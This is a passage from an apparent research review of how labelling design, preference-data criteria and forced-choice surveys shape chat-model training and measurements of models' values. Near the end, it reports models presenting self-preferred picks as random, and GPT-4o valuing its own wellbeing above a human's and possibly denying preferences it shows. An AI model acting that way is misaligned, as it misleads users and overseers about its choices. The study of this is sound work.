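A few studies allow a comparison between the effects of task design and labeller. In the 2022 experiment, differences between labellers accounted for only 3% of the variation in labels. In Reiter and colleagues' study, where models did the labelling, which mattered more depended on the label. The share of tweets flagged as offensive language varied with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across designs and 3.3 across models. For hate speech, the figures were 5.7 and 6.9, so the choice of model mattered somewhat more.

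*Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports an experiment with 104 people, some with lived experience relevant to the texts. Asking about lived experience before the task raised the average harm rating by 0.28 among people who had it and by 0.40 among those who did not. Without those questions, the two groups differed by 0.20. In this small sample, asking the questions affected ratings more than lived experience did.

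Adding labellers reduces the error from differences between individuals, but not the effect of the screen they use. If people's individual rates of flagging tweets have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for 184 labellers, the number who used Kern and colleagues' single screen, has a standard error of about 15 / √184 = 1.1 points. A screen that lowers everyone's rate by 7 points still lowers the average by 7.

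Such an effect is also hard to detect afterwards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model in which a label is the sum of the item's true value, its difficulty, the labeller's lasting tendencies and passing influences such as tiredness. If every labeller uses the same screen, an analyst cannot separate the screen's effect from the true value. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, described in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), labellers answer ten graded questions about each comment. The results are corrected for how severe each labeller is, but that correction cannot remove an effect the questions have on every labeller.

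However, differences between labellers do not average out if recruitment favours one group. A pool with few native speakers could miss much of the hate speech, whatever the design of the labelling screen. A developer with such a pool would probably gain more from recruiting different labellers than from redesigning the screen.

### Borrowing from survey research

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that people who collect training data should treat labelling as a survey. A labeller has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to one of the answers offered, and can take a shortcut at any step. They recommend testing the questions on a few people before the main task, putting definitions in the question itself because people rarely open links, recording how long labellers spend on each screen, and publishing the full instrument.

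Some concerns about surveys apply less to labelling offensive text. When researchers offered half of their labellers a "don't know" answer, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, people chose the coin flip 30% of the time. Labellers may find it easier to recognise an insult than to choose between two patients.

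Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also favour a separate yes-or-no question for each label, because people often skip options in a list, although they note that this format can encourage people to say "yes" regardless. They cite Kern and colleagues as evidence that separate screens produce better models, but the support is modest. Models trained on labels from two screens, with hate speech asked about first, scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than single-screen models on three of four measures and slightly lower on the fourth. A higher count of hate speech also doesn't show that the labels are more accurate, because there is no agreed true count to compare it with.

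Kern and colleagues concluded that no version of their labelling screen was clearly the best and suggested using several within one project. A test set labelled with several versions would also make a model's score depend less on which screen the labellers used.

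## Rating criteria in preference data for chat models

People who compare chatbot answers have a vaguer task than people who look for hate speech. An answer can be accurate but rude, or friendly but too long. The designers of a preference dataset decide which qualities labellers judge, whether labellers judge those qualities separately or together, and which answers they see.

### Three descriptions of a good answer

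*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences for an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked to a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In one task, they asked for help with ordinary written work and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It dropped every comparison in which a worker chose the weakest available preference, so the data contain no ties.

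The workers made roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the main assistant, the team trained one reward model on a mixture of the two. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, the company also trained assistants on the helpfulness data alone, and these were significantly more harmful.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The labellers then ranked pairs of the same answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second network, the *cost model*, on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives unsafe answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

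In *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, labellers rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4. The designers chose these attributes because an older dataset had led to answers that were sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. The three designs lead to different reward models:

| Dataset | What labellers judge | Which answers they judge | What developers can train |
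|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Which response is more helpful, or which is more harmful | Different conversations for each question | One reward model for both qualities |
| Safe RLHF | Which answer is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether each is safe | The same pairs for both questions | A reward model and a cost model |
| HelpSteer | Five ratings | One answer at a time | A model that predicts five scores, which the developer combines |

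None of HelpSteer's five attributes covers harm. The ratings also do not show whether more of a quality is better. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering finished models, aims for high helpfulness and coherence but low verbosity, a target its developers chose.

Labellers who rate several qualities separately may not judge them separately. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later version of the dataset, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.943, up from 0.85 in the original, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Labellers may think that a helpful answer is mostly a correct one, or they may form a single impression and give both qualities the same score. If a developer averages the five ratings, these two nearly identical ratings make up 40% of the total, much as splitting an objective into parts raises its weight. The correlation between verbosity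 and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the original dataset to 0.06 in *HelpSteer2*.

### Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Bai and colleagues report a tension between the two qualities. Reward models they trained mainly on data for one quality did much worse than chance on data for the other. The tension could reflect a conflict in what people want, or it could come from the prompts that went with each question.

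Suppose that in ordinary conversations, labellers prefer the response that does more of what the user asked 80% of the time, and in hostile conversations they judge that response more harmful 80% of the time. A reward model trained only on the ordinary conversations learns to score the more compliant response higher, so it predicts only 20% of the hostile comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The labellers want help with harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, so they aren't giving up any helpfulness for safety, and a model that takes the request into account can get 80% right on both kinds of conversation.

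The results fit this explanation fairly well. Reward models trained on the mixture learned to favour help in one setting and polite refusals in the other. Larger models did better on both kinds of data at once and depended less on the proportions of each. If the conflict were in people's values, a larger reward model should not reduce it.

Bai and colleagues also partly blamed the harmlessness task. Because workers always continued with the more harmful response, those conversations got steadily worse and contained few examples of handling a hostile user well. The team advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

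In the design used by Dai and colleagues, labellers judge which of two answers to the same prompt is more helpful and which is more harmless, so a conflict between the two judgements cannot come from a difference in prompts. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer responds fully, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer counts as more helpful because it follows the request more completely, and the refusal counts as more harmless. Labellers had to treat the two criteria independently, so they could not rate the full answer as unhelpful on the grounds that it assists a would-be murderer. For prompts like this, the definition of helpfulness creates part of the conflict.

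The team also ran something close to a bridge study, in which labellers gave a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training. They agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Labellers may weigh the two qualities differently or be unsure what an overall preference should cover, but the overall label does not record either reason.

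A model trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The two models differed in training method as well as labels, so the comparison cannot show how much the separate questions contributed. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better results from separate preferences, but the training method and labels both differed there too.

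The usual way to combine two scores is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With a multiplier of ν, the dangerous answer scores 3 − 2ν and the refusal scores 2ν, so the dangerous answer wins whenever ν is below 0.75. Dai and colleagues instead maximise the reward subject to a limit on cost:

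maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d sets how strict the limit is. During training, the weight on cost rises when the model breaks the limit and falls when the model is safely within it. The team tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable weight did.

The Moral Machine voting system lacked prohibitions, and a limit is closer to a prohibition than any fixed weight is. But this limit applies to the average, so very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method also doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit.

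Human judges found the model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. Their ratings imply that they would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. A weak model can evidently improve in both ways at once, although the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness may be sharper for a model that is already good at both.

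The prompts and task design probably account for most of the measured conflict, but a real conflict remains when the same information could help one person and harm another. For example, a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone at risk of suicide. People can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept in such cases, and a labeller who does not know who is asking has to guess.

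### Rating answers and ranking them

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether labellers express the same preferences in two common formats. In one, they rated each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and chose the better one or "equal". The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The team turned the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and compared the results for 500 pairs:

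| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The two formats therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs. GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs in the same way, and its ratings and rankings disagreed on 58%. If people's ratings and rankings had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 33% of the time, so the 40.6% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

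However, the format may not be the main cause. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's rankings matched the majority view of three others. They found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%. The comparisons aren't identical, but ratings and rankings seem to differ about as much as people do when they use the same format. Much of the 59% probably reflects close calls, as the team found that inconsistent pairs were closer in quality.

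Whether labellers rate or rank answers seems to change what some of them pay attention to. In one example, those who ranked the answers preferred a dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense answer down for ignoring the instructions. The paper's abstract describes roughly the opposite pattern, with dense answers getting higher ratings and accuracy deciding the rankings, so it's hard to predict which qualities labellers will favour in each format.

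To test the effect on models, the team trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings. All the training data came from GPT-3.5 because there was too little human data. The team removed "equal" judgments, which GPT-3.5 had given for 47.1% of pairs, from the rankings data. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

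When people judged by ranking, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks won 39.2% and the rankings model's picks won 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the ratings model improved on a random answer by 5.0 points and the rankings model by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues concluded that each format favours the model trained on it. The 5.9-point gap under ranking is only about two standard errors, even if people judged all 553 instructions, and the 0.7-point gap under rating could easily be due to chance. Still, a developer who used only the ranking test would have thought the rankings model clearly better, when the rating test showed almost no difference.

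### Shorter scales and lost disagreement

A later study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when developers simplify ratings before training. The 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers came from a model without safety training, so that participants would see some offensive ones.

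The team then trained seven open models on different versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. Participants had used only the five-point scale. The team made the shorter scales by merging their answers, and dropped the neutral ones for the two-point version. The experiment therefore shows how discarding detail from existing ratings affects training, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

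Participants disagreed about most answers. The 1,761 prompts and answers had 3.1 raters each on average, and the toxicity, helpfulness and other ratings varied in about 85% of cases. How the team handled this disagreement mattered more than the length of the scale:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
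| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The amount of data varied too. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 examples, while keeping only unanimous ratings would leave about 260 if full agreement was as rare for toxicity as for the other qualities. The comparison between averages and majority ratings is fairer, because both give at most one example per answer. Suppose two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, giving ratings of 1, 1 and 5. The majority rating is 1, the same as if the third person had not replied. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the third person's rating still affects the result.

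Ali and colleagues argue that disagreement contains useful information about safety. Their results support this for toxicity, but they count any reduction in toxicity as an improvement. This measure does not show whether a model's answers better match what the participants wanted, which is harder to define when participants disagree.

These choices had a larger effect than who rated the answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while using every rating instead of the majority made a difference of 0.084. The qualities also overlapped. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not statistically significantly different from the 0.083 gained by training on emotional awareness ratings.

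### Answers that nobody could choose

Labellers can only choose among the answers they see, and language models usually write those answers. When a user says that they are struggling with a loss, for example, some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that writes the answers almost never mentions faith, the data cannot record the preference for faith-based answers, however many people hold it.

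In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how common this problem is. They surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, participants chose among one model's default answer and three answers prepared by the team to express different values. The main analysis used two scales by Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, the creator of the four-goal index. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression.

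People in every country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their average scores fell at the secular and self-expressive ends. The models' scores covered only 41% of the range of people's scores.

Preference datasets often offer four answers per prompt, which developers get by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. On average, only 15% of such sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. If each answer had an independent 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would contain one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). At that rate, a developer would need about 22 answers per prompt for 60% of sets to contain a traditional answer.

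Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking one model to write them all together and make them represent diverse values. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then tested whether models could learn each value from the two kinds of data. GPT-4o chose the answer in each pair that better matched a given value, so the preference was the same throughout and only the options changed. Models fine-tuned on ordinary options beat the original model about as often as expected by chance, even when 21 different models had written the options. Models fine-tuned on the more varied options won around 70–90% of the time. This is strong evidence that the options can prevent a model from learning a preference, at least for these two scales.

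The team used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how often people disagree. The method still leaves part of the category scheme to a language model, which selects the diverse values to include, so any value it does not generate will be missing.

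### Values and surface features that always occur together

Varied options don't show which of two features a person values if the two always appear together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who explain the treatment options at length. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude from these choices either that the patient values explanations or that the patient prefers family doctors.

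The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. It pairs 11 "deep" values, such as justice and not harming others, with 20 superficial features, such as formal or informal language. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The test question then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but speaks informally or one that promotes justice but speaks formally.

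The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the examples cannot settle this. Let v be the user's weight on the value and s the weight on the superficial feature. In every example, the chosen option is ahead on both, so the difference in score is v + s. In the test question, the option with the preferred value is ahead on one and behind on the other, so the difference is v − s. Quite different users therefore produce the same examples:

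| Weight on the value | Weight on the superficial feature | Choose the usual option in the examples | Follow the value in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

As with omitted attributes, adding more examples of the same kind does not help. The models' results were almost identical with 5, 20 and 40 examples.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models on 12,000 questions each. The models followed the value 30% of the time overall, while picking at random would give 50%. All nine were below chance. The team also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value:

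| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

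Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning lowered the rate, apparently because the models' explanations often focused on the superficial features. Results varied by value, and models followed tradition 51% of the time.

The examples support both predictions equally well, so the 30% figure shows that these models lean towards the superficial explanation and is not an error rate in the usual sense. People might lean the other way, but none of the benchmark's three human studies gave them the same task. In the closest one, participants were told which value the user held and picked the matching option 91% of the time. Language models given this information were also highly accurate. The models therefore seem to recognise a value when someone names it, but rarely infer it from a list of choices.

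The benchmark puts its examples in the prompts of finished models rather than training the models on them. Ashkinaze and colleagues see the results as a sign of tendencies the models acquired in earlier training, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of comparisons might generalise differently. Real data also rarely pair two features perfectly, and even a few examples that separate them would give a model some evidence of which one is preferred. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

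### Recovering the features behind recorded choices

Developers can look for such pairings in their own data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that doesn't need a list of attributes in advance. It has three steps:

1. A program converts each answer to a list of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network, a *sparse autoencoder*, then learns to describe each difference with about four features out of a possible 32.
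2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that fail a test on new pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The first two steps need no human judgements. They identify what the researchers call measurable preferences, the ways the paired answers differ. A developer can therefore check whether the options cover the intended range before paying people to compare them. In PRISM, an earlier dataset with answers from 21 models, the options differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, as its designers intended.

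The third step shows which features people favoured. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability appeared to lose because it had little to do with the prompt. The request for diverse values had apparently produced answers that raised environmental concerns unprompted. Labellers were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these data could still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

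The method also revealed conflicts between datasets that developers often combine. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of model answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because the other answer supplied the harmful content. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, going along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The datasets differ in both who judged the answers and what they were asked. Anthropic's workers had a separate task about harm, while LMArena's visitors cast one vote that covers everything.

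To test whether such findings are useful, the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would get 25%. A model trained after the reversal picked it in 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. Reversing the labels replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers', which is easier to defend for toxic content than for most disagreements about values.

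The features are only correlated with people's choices and may not have caused them. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the method is unlikely to detect correctness, the quality most closely tied to helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead prompt a language model to write principles that explain the recorded choices. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

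For 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, labellers wrote down why they preferred an answer, which provides another check on the features. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, at least one active feature matched the written explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. Some of the remaining explanations were too brief or vague to match any feature, but others may give reasons that the 32 features don't cover.

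## Forced choices used to measure language models' values

Researchers also give value surveys to language models to find out what they have learned from training. The procedure is almost the same as with people, and again the answers offered can affect the results.

### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering*, a team based mainly at the Center for AI Safety wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The team asked 23 models which of two such outcomes they would prefer, 20 times for each sampled pair and ten times in each order. It then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², using a relative of the Bradley–Terry model:

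P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

The team tested this formula on pairs left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences but only 50.3% of those of a simulated model that answered at random. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models.

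The team calls preferences coherent when they are complete (the model can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (the preferences contain no cycles). It concludes that value systems emerge in models "in a meaningful sense". As evidence, it reports that simple classifiers could predict larger models' utilities from the models' internal activations. Larger models were also more likely to name their highest-utility option when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

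The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, the team fitted the utility of saving N lives as a·ln(N) + b, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. The team notes that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

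A rate of ten to one does not necessarily mean a strong preference. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is

exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

so ten to one requires a gap of 2.3a between b₁ and b₂. With variances of 1 and a = 1, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. With a = 0.2, it would do so only 63% of the time, but it would also pick ten lives over one in the same country only 63% of the time. The same exchange rate can therefore come from a strong national bias or from a weak response to numbers.

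The team repeated the survey in seven languages, with typing errors, with different question wordings and option labels, and in the middle of software engineering tasks. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions, but no version let the model decline to choose.

The method could still record some ties. On close pairs, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", but the order no longer mattered when the amount was $1,000 or $10,000. The team interprets this habit as a way to express indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. However, the method cannot distinguish indifference from an objection to the comparison. The team acknowledges that utilities can represent moral prohibitions only awkwardly, with infinite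 values.

### Adding a neutral midpoint

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in 100% of comparisons. Khan and colleagues concluded that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question format.

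Models do not always choose a neutral answer when one is available. They rarely chose to flip a coin between kidney patients. GPT-4o's developers may have trained it more thoroughly against ranking nationalities than against ranking patients. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than estimating exchange rates, so their result does not show how GPT-4o would answer if the numbers of lives differed. Choosing "No preference" between ten American lives and one Japanese life would not value each life equally.

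Khan and colleagues tested five models on 180 opinion survey questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for only an answer's number instead of its full text, often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. In another test, models judged cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models to compare two letters instead of rating each one significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, as did asking for reasons first.

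These results need not contradict the stability reported in *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies measured different things. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so their overall ranking can stay much the same even if the answers to close comparisons change. The survey questions and cover letters probably involved more close comparisons.

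### Stated and revealed preferences in three stages

*Mind the Gap* tested how neutral answers affect the match between a model's *stated preferences*, the values it endorses in the abstract, and its *revealed preferences*, the actions it chooses in a described situation. The study covered 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. Earlier researchers had derived these values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

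To measure stated preferences, the team asked models which of two values should take priority, wording the question five ways for each pair. The expanded version also let models answer that the values should have equal weight, or that it depends or the model cannot decide.

To measure revealed preferences, the team used 3,000 scenarios from a dataset called AIRiskDilemmas. A scenario might describe the model as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, then offer two actions. A language model had labelled the values that supported each action, and people had checked the labels. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values supporting it and a loss for those supporting the other. The team turned these results into Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points. The expanded version added "Equal" and "Depends" here too.

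The team then measured the rank correlation between the two orderings of the 16 values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how that match related to capability among the 16 models with capability scores:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of match with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
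| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Only the correlation of 0.58 was statistically significant. The team argues that allowing neutral answers improved the match in the second stage by removing comparisons on which a model had only a weak preference. The result supports the claim that models have some real priorities, because the values they ranked decisively when they could abstain also helped predict their forced choices in the dilemmas.

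In the third stage, many models rarely chose between the actions. Versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked an action. Neutral rates had already been high for stated preferences, ranging from 48.2% to 100% across models. The team excluded models with neutral rates above 99% from the correlations.

The low correlations in the third stage don't show that stated values are unrelated to choices. If a model is neutral on 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 remain for ranking 16 values. The expected correlation between two noisy rankings is roughly

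true correlation × √(reliability of one ranking × reliability of the other)

where reliability is how well a ranking would correlate with a fresh one made in the same way. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and both reliabilities are 0.9. The expected result is 0.63, but it falls to 0.30 if the reliability of the revealed ranking drops to 0.2. Noise alone should not make the result systematically negative, so the few dilemmas on which models still choose may also be unusual.

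The team also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly. This rarely helped and consistently lowered the match for Claude models.

The "Depends" option covers two different answers: that more facts would settle the matter, and that the model cannot decide. It also doesn't specify what to do. For example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial must either report a problem or not, and waiting for more facts has consequences too.

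### Reasons in free text

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons that people and models gave in their own words and that were categorised afterwards. The data are 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 51,776 human verdicts and reasons. Ten models judged the same dilemmas. Because models may have seen the forum in training, GPT-4o mini first rewrote the posts, and the team kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum.

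A language model extracted 3,783 distinct value expressions from the reasons. The team used clustering software, GPT-4o mini and five human reviewers to reduce these to 60 values. Models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so models mostly gave the same leading reasons as people but far fewer others.

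This design can reveal values that a survey designer would not have listed. But the percentages depend on how the team grouped the expressions, as they did with the open answers in the kidney study.

The comparison is also between many people and a few models. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts, generally from different people, while the models' answers came from repeated samples. The gap within a single dilemma was smaller. On a scale of value diversity from 0 to 1, Russo and colleagues found an average of 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, these figures correspond to about ten equally common values per dilemma for people and seven for models.

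Counting how often a model's answers mention a value does not measure that value's weight in trade-offs either. Every answer can mention autonomy even when the verdicts depend on something else, since the written reasons may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

The verdicts were still a forced choice. The forum also lets people say that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, or that they need more information, but the team kept only "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong". These two made up 98.6% of comments, so neutral verdicts were less popular here than the view that cars should treat men and women equally.

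The models gave a narrow range of reasons partly by default. When the team gave them sets of values that people often mention on similar topics, the top-ten share fell to 51.3%. The average gap between models' and people's verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8.

### Sorting 140 statements

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) kept a fixed list but replaced pairs with a single large sorting task. It used *Q methodology*, in which people sort statements into columns of fixed size and researchers look for groups who sort them in similar ways. The 35 participants placed 140 moral statements in nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). The two outermost columns held eight statements each, and the middle one held 28.

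Each of the 12 models ranked all 140 statements from first to last, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the team cut each ranking into columns of the same sizes as those people used. The constraint was slightly looser for people because they could leave statements in the same column unranked. By my count of the column sizes, 1,186 of the 9,730 possible pairs, or about 12%, share a column.

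The participants' sorts fell into three groups, which the team named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. The models' average rankings resembled these only weakly. The median correlation with the closest human profile was 0.143, and the highest was 0.332.

The team's main measure, which compares the pattern of relationships between statements, is harder to interpret. This pattern comes from differences between individuals in human data, but from differences between repeated runs in a model's data. A model that gives the same ranking every time therefore has no score, even if its ranking matches a human profile perfectly. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had no score for this reason.

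Rewording the instructions changed GPT-5.1's rankings a great deal. At the lower randomness setting, its average rankings under two wordings correlated at only 0.099. Part of this difference is noise, because its repeated rankings under the original wording had an average correlation of only about 0.48.

Like the parents' rankings of children's qualities, a sort cannot show whether the respondent accepts the trade-off. The respondent may reject a statement placed at −4, or may consider it only a little less important than the other 132. The middle column cannot serve as an indecision option, because every respondent must put exactly 28 statements there.

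### When a neutral answer hides a preference

GPT-4o's "No preference" between nationalities has at least two possible explanations. The model may not favour either nationality, in which case the forced-choice ranking is an artefact. Or it may have learned to give an acceptable answer when asked but still favour one nationality when deciding who gets help, in which case the forced choice reveals a real preference.

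A third explanation is that the model's priorities conflict, which could also explain a coin flip between kidney patients. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) modelled such conflicts in people mathematically. Their results suggest that letting people report indecision can make it possible to learn their preferences with considerably fewer questions.

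Changing the options slightly can help distinguish indifference from an objection to the comparison. A model that is indifferent between saving one person in either of two countries should choose to save two people in one country over one in the other. A model that objects to comparing nationalities may still stay neutral. This test still measures only the model's stated choices.

A stronger test compares a model's neutral answer with its choices when they have consequences. Researchers could ask a model about two countries with a neutral answer available, then have it distribute grants as an agent, with the countries' names swapped between otherwise identical applications. If the grants change with the names, the model had a preference that its neutral answer didn't show. Detecting a 55–45 split with 80% probability would take about 780 independent choices, so a short test could easily miss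 a small bias.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran a similar test on leisure activities. They asked models which activities they preferred, then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. They did this even when they had access to a clock they could have used to randomise, and they mostly presented their picks as random. A model's claim to be neutral is therefore weak evidence that its choices are neutral.

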